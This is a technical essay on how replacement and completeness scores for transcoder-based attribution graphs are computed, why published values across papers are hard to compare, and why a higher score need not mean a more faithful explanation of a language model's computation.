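| Program | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |
| Person | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |

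The program chose its 458 features from a graph of 1,182. The person pinned fewer than 2% of that graph's features and still reached a completeness score of 0.70. The program pinned over 20 times as many, which raised completeness by 0.13 and replacement by 0.23.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, the values of 0.53 and 0.83 describe only this one graph. The paper's glossary gives an average R of 0.69 and C of 0.89 over 82 entities in four subject areas, but its reference to the supporting section is broken. These averages are also well above the Dallas subgraph's scores. They might be scores of the graphs before the program selected features from them, so quoting them as typical of subgraphs would be unsafe.

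The last column of the table comes from an experiment on the model itself. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features of one state, such as California, and amplified those of Texas, to see whether the model would then answer "Austin". They tried this from each of the other 49 states. The program's supernodes and the person's did almost equally well, even though their replacement scores are far apart. (Only the Texas features differed between the two. The features of the other states always came from the program, because nobody had annotated those graphs by hand.)

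Two control experiments show what the scores leave out. In one, Birardi and Paulo kept the person's features but shuffled the supernode labels, and none of the 49 swaps worked. The shuffled version would have the same R and C as the original, because both scores depend only on which features are in the subgraph. In the other, they ignored labels and amplified the features with the most influence in the Dallas graph. With the top 100 features, 6 of 49 swaps worked, although these features carried about twice as much influence per swap as the program's.

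The second comparison is less clear-cut because the labelled methods could try seven combinations of supernodes for each swap (the city, the state, the capital, and every mixture of them) and count the best result, while the influence-ranked features were all used at once. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo let the influence-ranked features borrow the program's labels and try the same combinations, and 63% to 82% of the swaps worked, depending on the number of features. They regard that run as unfair because the labels were what they wanted to test. Still, it suggests that the influence ranking picked out useful features, and that the difficulty was knowing which of them to amplify together.

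Outside the Dallas example there is no human subgraph, so the larger experiment had only controls for comparison. It covered 2,762 swaps in four subject areas. The labelled features succeeded in 73% of swaps between US states, 78% for books, 42% for products and 19% for paintings, while random features matched for number and layer never succeeded in more than 8%. All these results come from one small model and from questions that need two steps of factual recall.

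### Why Anthropic doesn't score its own diagrams

The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues use to explain their findings, like the one for "DAG", are also hand-picked subgraphs. They say they deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but "boring", such as the features that register "this is a math problem" when the model adds two numbers. In a score, each omission would count as a failure to explain. They also leave readers to judge whether the features in each group belong together.

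Birardi and Paulo compared graphs for different entities in the same subject area and looked for features that appear in both graphs with the same label. Most of these shared features handle things like prepositions, the word "is", or the general form of the task. The shared features carried 53% of the total influence in the graphs about US states and 25% in those about books. A diagram that showed everything specific to Dallas but left out the shared features could therefore lose about half of the influence.

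Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work look at families of similar prompts and set aside the features that appear in all of them. A score for the remaining diagram would need a new rule for those features, because counting them as errors would bring back the original problem, and deleting them would inflate the score, as deleting F1 did.

### Caps on the number of traced features

Some features are missing from a graph before anyone prunes it, because the software stops after a set number. The default limit in circuit-tracer is 7,500, and Birardi and Paulo chose 5,000. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, so a prompt of about 85 tokens reaches 7,500. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 per token, so a prompt of about 32 tokens does.

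If unexplored features count as errors, exploring more features can only raise R and C, by the reverse of the argument about removed features. The scores of a capped graph are therefore lower bounds on those of the full graph. If unexplored features are left out entirely instead, the scores can be too high or too low, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

The raw edge weights show which rule a program follows, because those into a feature should add up to its input, apart from any bias terms. If F1 were missing from the small graph, F2's remaining edges would add up to 2 − 2 = 0, although its input is 4. A shortfall like this means some inputs are missing from the graph altogether.

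Birardi and Paulo's subgraphs are also cut in several stages. They come from graphs with a cap of 5,000 features and a node threshold of 80%. From these, Birardi and Paulo keep the features that make up 95% of the influence, and the labelling rules remove more. Counting removed features as errors, rather than dropping them, can only lower R. The R of 0.53 for the Dallas subgraph is therefore a share of the influence in the full graph only if every stage counted the features it removed as errors. Otherwise it is a share of the influence left after an earlier cut, and the value for the full graph would be lower.

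## What values have been reported, and can they be compared?

Scores of unpruned graphs should be the easiest to compare because they don't depend on a choice of which nodes to drop, but few researchers have published any. The table lists published values for graphs built from transcoders. It leaves out the subgraph scores of Birardi and Paulo and the scores in *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, whose graphs use sparse autoencoders.

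| Model | Transcoders (features per layer) | Active features per token | Prompts | Pruned? | R | C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | PLTs with skip connections (probably 131,072) | not stated | probably 260 | probably not | 0.723 | not stated | Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | CLT (24,576) | 10.0, probably per layer | not stated | not stated | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Draye and colleagues, 2026 |
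| GPT-2, 12 layers | CLT (probably the same one) | as above | 1 | not stated | 0.77 | not stated | Draye and colleagues, 2026 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | CLT (65,536) | 22.5, probably per layer | not stated | not stated | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Draye and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | CLT, JumpReLU (32,768) | 452 | 100 | no | 0.589 | 0.897 | Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | CLT, TopK within each layer (32,768) | 360 | 100 | no | 0.577 | 0.894 | Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 |
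| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | CLT, TopK across a batch (32,768) | 289 | 100 | no | 0.578 | 0.889 | Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | CLT, TopK across layers (32,768) | 360 | 100 | no | 0.617 | 0.902 | Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 |

The table doesn't establish that the CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama are better than the ones for Qwen3-8B, although they look much better at first glance. The rows differ in almost everything that affects the scores, and some of the entries are vague.

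Draye and colleagues give a single rounded pair of scores for two different models, without the prompts or any pruning thresholds. They also don't say whether their counts of active features are per layer or for the whole model. Per layer is more plausible, because a total of 10.0 for GPT-2 would mean fewer than one active feature per layer on a typical token, yet the CLT explains 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Counts per layer would make the totals about 120 for GPT-2 and 360 for Llama.

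The value of 0.723 comes from a side experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders and R fell to 0.705.

The two broadest comparisons of transcoder designs hardly appear in the table because their results are in charts. The charts do show how the designs ranked.

### CLTs, PLTs and neurons in Anthropic's evaluation

Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores over 260 short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, excluding books. They built unpruned graphs of the 18-layer model from CLTs, PLTs and the model's own neurons, varying the size of the transcoders. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

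Both designs have the same number of features in this comparison, but a CLT feature has more decoder vectors, so the CLT for the 18-layer model has about five times as many parameters as the PLTs. When Ameisen and colleagues instead compared the designs using the same amount of training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Some of the gain in the main comparison therefore probably comes from the extra parameters.

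For the neuron graphs, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero and counted what was lost as error. The threshold matters a great deal, since a very high one turns nearly everything into error. They chose the point at which the surviving neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as the features of their smallest transcoders. This is a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but a different interpretability test could change the threshold and therefore the score.

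*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* fixes the number of active units instead. It keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and plots R against the number of units per token for 30 prompts. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons. TopK transcoders, which keep the $k$ largest activations and zero the rest, did not score higher than the neurons in that range.

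Whether per-layer transcoders beat neurons on this score depends on which transcoders are used. The same paper offers a possible reason why the gap is not larger. In the late layers of the Gemma models, more than half of all feature activations come from features whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron, so the transcoders have partly relearned the neurons they were supposed to replace.

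### The sweeps on GPT-2 and Llama

Allowing more active features usually raises R, so one transcoder's score is weak evidence about the quality of its design. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained each design several times on GPT-2 at different levels of sparsity and plotted R against the average number of active features per token. Each trained transcoder is a point on this chart, and each design is a curve. One design is better than another if its curve is higher at the same number of active features.

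They used 100 million training tokens and 260 prompts, and matched the designs roughly by parameters:

| Design | Features per layer | Vectors to train, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 131,072 | 3.1 million |
| CLT | 32,768 | 2.9 million |

The last column counts one encoder vector per feature and one decoder vector for each layer that the feature writes to. The PLTs have four times as many features as the CLT, whereas Anthropic's PLTs had the same number as its CLT.

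CLTs still generally did better than PLTs, at least in the range that matters for reading graphs, which is a few hundred active features per token or fewer. But Lindsey and colleagues add that the PLTs were not dramatically worse. This is consistent with the Anthropic result, where CLTs had a large lead and five times the parameters. Comparing the two results doesn't cleanly test whether the extra parameters explain the larger lead, because the models also differ in depth and the transcoders in size. CLTs also beat PLTs on Llama-3.2-1B.

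"Incremental" CLTs, which share decoder weights between layers, were meant to provide the benefits of a CLT with fewer resources. They scored about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters.

Activation function mattered less than whether the model was a CLT or a PLT. For CLTs on GPT-2, JumpReLU did best, with ReLU slightly behind and TopK a solid alternative. For PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK were about equal, and on Llama all three functions were similar. JumpReLU and ReLU were harder to tune, because their sparsity depends on several interacting settings, and bad settings leave many features that never activate.

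Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B was meant to have 360 active features per token but got stuck at 452, and 41% of its features were dead. As mentioned earlier, it had the worst reconstruction but the second-best R. Because it had 25% more active features than the CLT that used TopK within each layer, the scores don't show which activation function would do better at equal density, so they neither confirm nor contradict the GPT-2 result.

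The CLT that used TopK across a batch has the opposite problem. During training, it keeps the strongest activations from a whole batch of tokens. A single prompt has no batch, so after training it uses a fixed threshold for each feature. The estimated thresholds were too high, which left 289 active features instead of 360. With 20% fewer active features, it still matches the per-layer version's R of 0.578, which could count in its favour.

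Only one pair in this group has equal density. TopK across layers lets the CLT spend its 360 active features wherever they help most, whereas TopK within layers forces it to use 10 in each. The flexible version scored 0.04 higher on R and 0.008 higher on C. (The name that Zhuo and colleagues give to the less flexible version, "Per-Layer TopK", is easy to misread. It is a CLT, and the paper reports no scores for PLTs.)

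### Which prompts the scores come from

Researchers don't pick prompts at random, and the rules they use affect the result. For their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues used the 80% confidence filter described earlier. Zhuo and colleagues describe their version of the filter in detail. They kept a prompt only if:

- Qwen3-8B's top prediction was the true next token,
- that token makes up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text,
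- it did not appear earlier in the prompt, and
- the cross-entropy of the prediction was above 0.2, which means a probability below about 82%.

The rule against repeated tokens probably lowers R, because it leaves out prompts where attention can copy the answer, like the "B" in the multiple-choice question, straight to the output.

The filter also selects different passages from the same text for GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, because a stronger model predicts more tokens correctly and is more confident about many of them. The passages selected for the stronger model are presumably harder. Using the same prompts for both models wouldn't solve this, because the weaker model would get many of them wrong, and its graphs would then explain incorrect predictions.

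The reported scores also come from different kinds of text. The Pile sample includes patent prose such as "the optical fiber 104 is optically", which continues with "coupled". Ameisen and colleagues also wrote a list of prompts to test basic abilities, such as "5 + 3 =". The often-quoted scores of 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for PLTs are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), which seems to come from this list. The 0.77 from Draye and colleagues is for another prompt of this type, 'The opposite of "large" is'. Nobody has published one transcoder's average scores on both kinds of prompt, so it isn't clear which kind scores higher.

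Zhuo and colleagues drew their prompts from the same mixture as their training data, which combined ordinary pretraining text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples in a ratio of 5:2:1. Scores on such familiar text are closer to a best case than to what one should expect for an arbitrary prompt.

The number of prompts limits the precision of a reported average. The published averages come without a measure of spread, but if we assume that R has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, the standard error of the average would be 0.009 for 260 prompts, 0.015 for 100 and 0.027 for 30. Comparisons within one study are more precise, because every design is tested on the same prompts and much of the variation cancels. Even so, the difference of 0.001 between two of the Qwen3-8B CLTs is too small to be meaningful.

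### Density and depth

Published counts of active features are not always in the same units. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has about 5 active features per layer on each token. The TopK CLTs for Qwen3-8B were allowed 10 per layer, the same as the CLT for GPT-2 if its count is per layer, and the CLT for Llama would have over 22. Transcoders with more active features have an advantage on both scores, so the high values for Llama are partly a result of using more features, which also gives a reader more to look at.

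The formula that links R, C and L helps to separate the errors at each step from the length of the paths. The best CLT for Qwen3-8B has almost the same R as the CLT graph of the single "telephone" prompt, but a much higher C:

| Graphs | R | C | Errors per step | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, best CLT, average of 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 | 0.098 | 3.9 |

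The Qwen3-8B graphs have about half as many errors per step and paths about twice as long, and these differences cancel in R. If their paths were as short as those in the first row, with the same errors per step, their R would be 1 − 0.098 × 1.95 = 0.81. The other three CLTs for Qwen3-8B have an implied L of 3.8 to 4.0, so the long paths are not specific to one design.

The difference may come from Qwen3-8B having twice as many layers as the 18-layer model, but the evidence for this is weak. The 18-layer values are for one prompt, and possibly for a pruned graph, which would have shorter paths. The scores for GPT-2 and Llama imply an L of 3 or 4, depending on how the software averages C, although these models have only 12 and 16 layers. If those values are right, path length in CLT graphs doesn't simply grow with the number of layers, and the higher R for the two small models comes mostly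 from fewer errors per step.

A smaller share of errors at each step doesn't necessarily mean a better transcoder. The Qwen3-8B graphs have the smaller share, even though the Qwen3-8B CLT leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained and the 18-layer CLT has a normalized error of about 11.5%. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel inside an error node but not between features, which lowers the error share more for the Qwen3-8B CLT because it is denser.

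### The first token

GPT-2's activations have a far larger norm at the first position of a text than anywhere else, which can lower the score of any transcoder. A transcoder trains on millions of ordinary positions and only a few of these outliers, so it is likely to reconstruct the outliers badly. Most of what attention heads then copy from the first position to later ones is error.

A made-up example shows how much leaving out the first position can change R. Suppose every node on a three-step chain receives 6 from the node before it, 1 from ordinary error nodes and 3 from error nodes at the first position. The chain's share is 0.6 at each step, so R is $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. Leaving out the first position raises the share to 6/7 and R to 0.63, even though the transcoder is the same.

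Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this by putting an end-of-text token in front of every prompt and excluding that token from the attribution. The extra token takes the position with the strange activations, so every real word moves to an ordinary one. They checked that the extra token doesn't affect GPT-2's loss.

Excluding the first position without adding a token would be worse, since it would remove a real word of the prompt. Even with the added token, the score describes only part of the computation, because the total leaves out whatever the model uses from the first position. The remaining shares are larger as a result.

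Zhuo and colleagues had the same problem in Qwen3-8B. In both training and evaluation, they discarded every token whose activation norm was more than 20 times the average, and nearly all of these were first tokens. This works for reconstruction error, which is an average over tokens. The effect on a graph is less clear, because later tokens can still attend to the first one. The paper doesn't describe how the graphs treat the first position. If they keep it, the CLT has to reconstruct vectors of a kind it wasn't trained on, and the scores are lower than they would be with the GPT-2 fix.

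Draye and colleagues don't mention the first token, so the scores of 0.723 for PLTs and 0.8 for a CLT on GPT-2 might also differ in how the first token was handled.

### Outputs, caps and software

Some studies trace back from one output token and others from several. Zhuo and colleagues use only the most probable token, which is always the correct one because of their filter. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a model is correct, traces back from up to ten, which is also the default in circuit-tracer.

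R for several tokens is the average of their separate scores, weighted by probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and the others score 0.1 lower, tracing all of them gives an R 0.06 lower than tracing the correct token alone. That difference is larger than the 0.04 gap between the best and second-best TopK CLTs for Qwen3-8B. The filter increases the effect by removing prompts on which the model is nearly certain, where the other tokens have little weight.

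The cap on traced features also varies. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 features and *CodeCircuit* at 8,192. With 360 active features per token, a 23-token prompt reaches even the higher cap. *CodeCircuit* also skips prompts of more than 550 characters, but a prompt just under that limit might have well over 100 tokens. Zhuo and colleagues instead traced every active feature at every position, and they cite the computation required as a reason for using only 100 prompts. If Draye and colleagues kept circuit-tracer's default cap, it could have left active features out of the graphs for all but short prompts on Llama.

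Zhuo and colleagues leave tokens and error nodes out of the average for C, as we do here. Including them would raise their best CLT's score from 0.902 to 0.922. The scores of their four designs differ by at most 0.013, so a one-line difference in code can change C more than the choice of activation function does.

The transcoders also differ in smaller ways. Ameisen et al. and Zhuo et al. use no bias terms, while the CLTs of Draye et al. have them in both the encoder and the decoder. Those decoder biases change the error shares if the software includes them in the error nodes.

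### What a usable score needs

These details are easy to report. For the best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, the description would be roughly as follows. The model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The CLT has 32,768 features per layer and 360 active per token in total. The graphs are unpruned, with every active feature traced, and cover 100 passages from held-out text, with the selection rule given above. They use one output token and absolute edge weights, and C is averaged over features and the output. The paper is the only source in the table that supplies all of these details, but it omits the spread between prompts and the treatment of the first position.

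Reporting both R and C is useful because together they give the mean path length. Comparing designs also requires an equal number of active features or, better still, a curve for each design like those in the GPT-2 sweep.

Small differences can be informative when conditions match. The scores for TopK across layers and TopK within layers differ by 0.04 with the same model, prompts, density and code. A difference of 0.2 between two papers may come from the prompts, the density and the first token, and nobody could tell how much of it is due to the transcoders.

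The published numbers suggest that unpruned CLT graphs typically have a replacement score of about 0.6 to 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.9 to 0.95. These values are for models with 12 to 36 layers and CLTs with roughly 10 to 20 active features per layer. Where the papers describe their prompts, the prompts are either short or ones the model completes correctly. A sparser CLT, with about 5 active features per layer, had a completeness score of 0.80 on the "telephone" prompt, so a completeness score below 0.9 doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong.

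Only two values of R are available for PLTs, too few to give a typical range. One is 0.72, an average on GPT-2 for transcoders with an added linear shortcut. The other is 0.37, for one prompt on the 18-layer model.

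## Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

A graph with a replacement score of 0.8 traces more of the influence on the output back to the prompt than a graph with a score of 0.6. It is a better explanation only if that influence matches what happens inside the original model and readers interpret the graph's features correctly. Some evidence supports the first condition, but a graph can score well and still explain very little.

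### Testing influence by switching features off

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts how much a feature affects the model's output. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Influence correlated best with this measured effect, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then by the feature's activation. This supports adding up all the paths from a feature to the output instead of counting only the direct edge.

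The rank correlation of 0.72 comes from a similar test on pairs of features. It could easily have been low, because when a feature switches off, inactive features can switch on and compensate, and then a large influence would go with a small effect. The correlation suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to disrupt the ranking.

Some of the agreement comes from the experimental setup, though. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns in their experiments, just as they do in the graph. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear in the original model too, so they describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". Indirect effects are the real test, because if the graph shows that A raises B and B raises C, switching off A will lower B almost automatically, but C may not fall. The 0.72 correlation covers both kinds of effect, so the correlation for indirect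 effects alone is probably lower.

Neither test switched off an error node, which would be a bigger and stranger change than switching off one feature. So even if influence ranked features perfectly, that wouldn't show that errors account for 39% of the output in a graph with a score of 0.61.

The tests also rank features within a graph, whereas people use the scores to compare graphs. To show that a higher score means a better explanation, researchers would need to draw hypotheses from many graphs and check whether those from high-scoring graphs hold up more often. The closest test to this is Birardi and Paulo's Dallas example, where the subgraph with the much higher replacement score did hardly any better in the swaps. This is weak evidence because it covers only one prompt.

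### Better reconstruction without a better score

A transcoder can get better by one measure while its replacement score stays the same or falls. Lindsey and colleagues found two examples.

One is the skip connection, which adds a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input straight to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + W_{skip}\,x + b.$$

The linear shortcut in a skip transcoder has no sparsity penalty, so it can capture whatever part of the MLP is roughly linear without using any features. Skip transcoders have a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs with the same number of active features. On GPT-2, however, their replacement scores were generally worse, except when very few features were active.

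The reason is that the input $x$ contains everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, including the parts that earlier transcoders missed. The shortcut passes those errors on. Suppose an MLP contributes 10 to the input of some later feature:

| | From features | From earlier errors, through the shortcut | Left over as new error | Total from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PLT | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
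| Skip PLT | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 10 |

The transcoder's reconstruction error falls from 4 to 1, but error nodes still supply 4 of the 10. The whole linear term lowers reconstruction error, while only the part that comes from features and tokens raises the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues think the shortcuts also amplify early errors, which would explain why the scores got worse instead of staying level.

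The replacement score is the better guide here, because tracing a feature back through a shortcut to an early error node explains no more than stopping at a late one. The result also varies with the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, skip transcoders still had a lower replacement score at any given reconstruction error, but their error fell enough to give them a net advantage over ordinary PLTs, though not over CLTs. Within one design, reconstruction error and the replacement score are closely correlated, so either can be used to choose between two versions of that design.

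The other example is the fine-tuning experiment behind the published score of 0.723. Lindsey and colleagues took a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2, put them all into the model at once without any error nodes, and trained them further so that the replacement model's predictions would be closer to the original's. They hoped that this would push the transcoders to capture the parts that matter for the output, and so shrink the role of the error nodes. It worked on the predictions but not on the graphs:

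| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance the transcoders leave unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

One possible explanation is that the transcoders learned to make up for each other's mistakes. In the full replacement model, a late transcoder receives a slightly wrong input and can learn to correct for it. In the local replacement model, every layer receives the right input, so the corrections are useless or even harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that they may have given reconstruction too little weight during fine-tuning, but they didn't pursue it further.

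It isn't obvious which set of transcoders is better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar split between measures. On Gemma 3 4B, its replacement model keeps only the strongest neurons in each layer and applies one trained linear map to the result. This model predicts the original's output better than transcoders do (by KL divergence), but its reconstruction error is much higher. Adding terms to the map lowered the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. As we saw earlier, though, neuron graphs have lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. The three measures therefore disagree about which is better, so a claim that one replacement model is "more faithful" than another needs to specify the measure.

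### A perfect score from raw neurons

A graph that keeps every neuron has no errors, so it gets a perfect score without a trained transcoder. But such a graph is nearly useless, because it is very large and only restates the model's arithmetic. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, and nearly all of them are non-zero on any token, so a ten-token prompt gives about 370,000 neuron nodes. At 88 active features per token, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model would give about 880 feature nodes on a prompt of that length.

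This means that a score says little without the number of active units and some measure of how interpretable they are.

A graph with a lower score can still be useful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses neuron graphs to study "distress" in Gemma 3 27B, a state in which the model produces strongly negative emotional language after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. After a language model filtered the candidates, the graph contained neurons clearly linked to apology and distress.

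Whether neurons are good enough depends on the concept. At their highest activations, neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features, but they are less interpretable over their whole range of activations. They also do badly on very specific concepts. The paper took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The text on which that feature was most active contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons.

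### Features with the wrong label

A graph's scores stay the same even if every label is wrong, as they did when the labels were shuffled in the Dallas experiment. Some labels probably are wrong.

Addition shows this most clearly, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 problems of the form $a + b$ with numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku after labelling the features in the usual way, by reading example texts, and found numerous mistakes in the labels. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it turned out to mean "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two are easy to confuse because the answer ends in 5 in both cases, but they are different steps of the calculation. The model first looks up 6 + 9, then uses the result, along with other lookups such as 7 + 8, to activate a feature for sums ending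 in 5. A reader with the wrong label would think the model had reached the result a step earlier than it had.

Most features, including those for refusal, can't be plotted on a grid of 10,000 clean cases. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the errors must be for the dozens of features that represent different shades of refusal.

Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts. Larger CLTs have higher replacement and completeness scores, but their features were more specific and so harder to summarise. A smaller CLT might have features at a more useful level, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Researchers work around this by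 grouping features by hand, but the scores don't measure whether the groups make sense.

A more general version of this problem concerns the shape of the model's representations. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can split a smooth curve into separate features. They may match the model's input and output very well on each prompt, which would give a high replacement score, and still miss the structure that connects the prompts.

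### Why the model attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the earlier word "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. So the graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" in the prompt.

That leaves out how the model picked the word, which is the interesting part. The model presumably attended to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" was "Aunt", which is also the current word. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism, called induction, in very small models using other methods. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards in this case.

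The scores would probably not give a warning, because copying a word takes a short path, and short paths tend to raise the replacement score. (Ameisen and colleagues don't give scores for this graph.)

The World War II question has the same problem. When Ameisen and colleagues looked further, they found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the model's choice, but the graph didn't show this because they act by steering attention.

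Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing a score from the residual streams at both:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the stream at the position that is looking, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might look at, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. If we write each stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error, then the score becomes a sum over pairs, and we can list the pairs that contribute most. Kamath and colleagues also work out how much each head contributed to each edge, so a reader can go from an edge to the heads behind it and then to the pairs of features behind each head.

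For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads read them. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The change required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

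This change to the graph also changed where the errors come from. With transcoders alone, the number of paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore needed features at every layer, so that each edge would pass through at most one head. They tried transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers and sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, but with these the errors accumulated in the residual stream, and error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, with edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that an edge through an MLP is no longer linear, so it may be accurate only very close to the prompt in question.

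They publish neither score for these graphs, and the scores wouldn't be comparable with those of transcoder graphs anyway, because a path now has to take a step at every layer. In a 30-layer model where errors supplied 5% of every node's input, the completeness score would be 0.95, but the replacement score would be about $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. A CLT graph with the same error share and two-step paths would have a replacement score of 0.90.

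Errors also appear in the explanation of attention, where neither score measures them. A head's attention score is a sum over pairs, and either or both members of a pair can be errors. If errors made up a fifth of the stream at each position and nothing cancelled, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the attention score would come from pairs without an error. The pairs are in lists attached to the edges, not in the matrix $A$, so the replacement score would be the same even if every pair involved an error.

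On the World War II question, the new graphs confirmed that heads attend to an option because "correct answer" features are active there. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. They then tried to find out what had activated the features. Part of the input came from features for "1945" and "end of World War 2", but the rest came through error nodes, so they could not trace it. Adding attention let them trace the computation one step further back before they reached error nodes again.

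### Features that something else switched off

Only active features get a node. If the model's answer depends on a feature being off, the graph has no place for it.

To explain a hallucination in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question it should have declined, we need to know what suppressed its "can't answer" features. A graph of the made-up answer would show only the active features and leave out the suppressed ones, even though its replacement score could be close to 1.

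Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person (Michael Jordan) and one about an invented person (Michael Batkin), and looking at the features active on at least one of them. Researchers who already suspect that a particular inactive feature matters can also add it to the graph by hand. But attribution graphs are appealing because they don't require a hypothesis in advance, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if a single active feature were switched off.

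### The same output by a different route

The replacement model can also produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a CLT could reconstruct the model's activations perfectly on its training data and still have learned a different function, with the difference showing up only on unusual inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this argument. If researchers judge a replacement by whether its outputs match, two mechanisms that always give the same output count as equally faithful, even if one corresponds to nothing in the original model. The paper compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, since findings in mice still have to be checked in humans.

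*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared as a blog post and as a paper at the ICML conference, gives a worked example. Its toy model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is +1 and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is +1. Its builders set the weights by hand, so the mechanism is known:

- The first layer has four neurons. Two of them detect the cases where $a$ and $b$ differ, and two detect the cases where $c$ and $d$ differ.
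- The second layer has one neuron, which adds up those four results and is active only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table, in which eight first-layer features activated on particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

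A graph built from this CLT would have no error nodes, so both scores would be 1. PLTs also reconstructed the toy model perfectly, so graphs built from them would score the same. But the CLT graph shows a one-step mechanism where the model has two steps. If someone cut the connection between the layers, the model would fail, though judging by the CLT graph, nothing would change.

The CLT's training favours this shortcut. Each active feature adds a penalty of $\tanh(c \cdot \|W\| \cdot a)$, where $c$ is a constant, $a$ is the feature's activation and $\|W\|$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. The penalty levels off as its argument grows. If the argument is 2, the penalty is 0.96, and doubling $\|W\|$ so that the feature writes to several more layers raises it only to about 1.00. Activating a second feature in a later layer could add up to 1 more. The total penalty is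 therefore much lower when an early feature writes the final result than when a later feature computes it.

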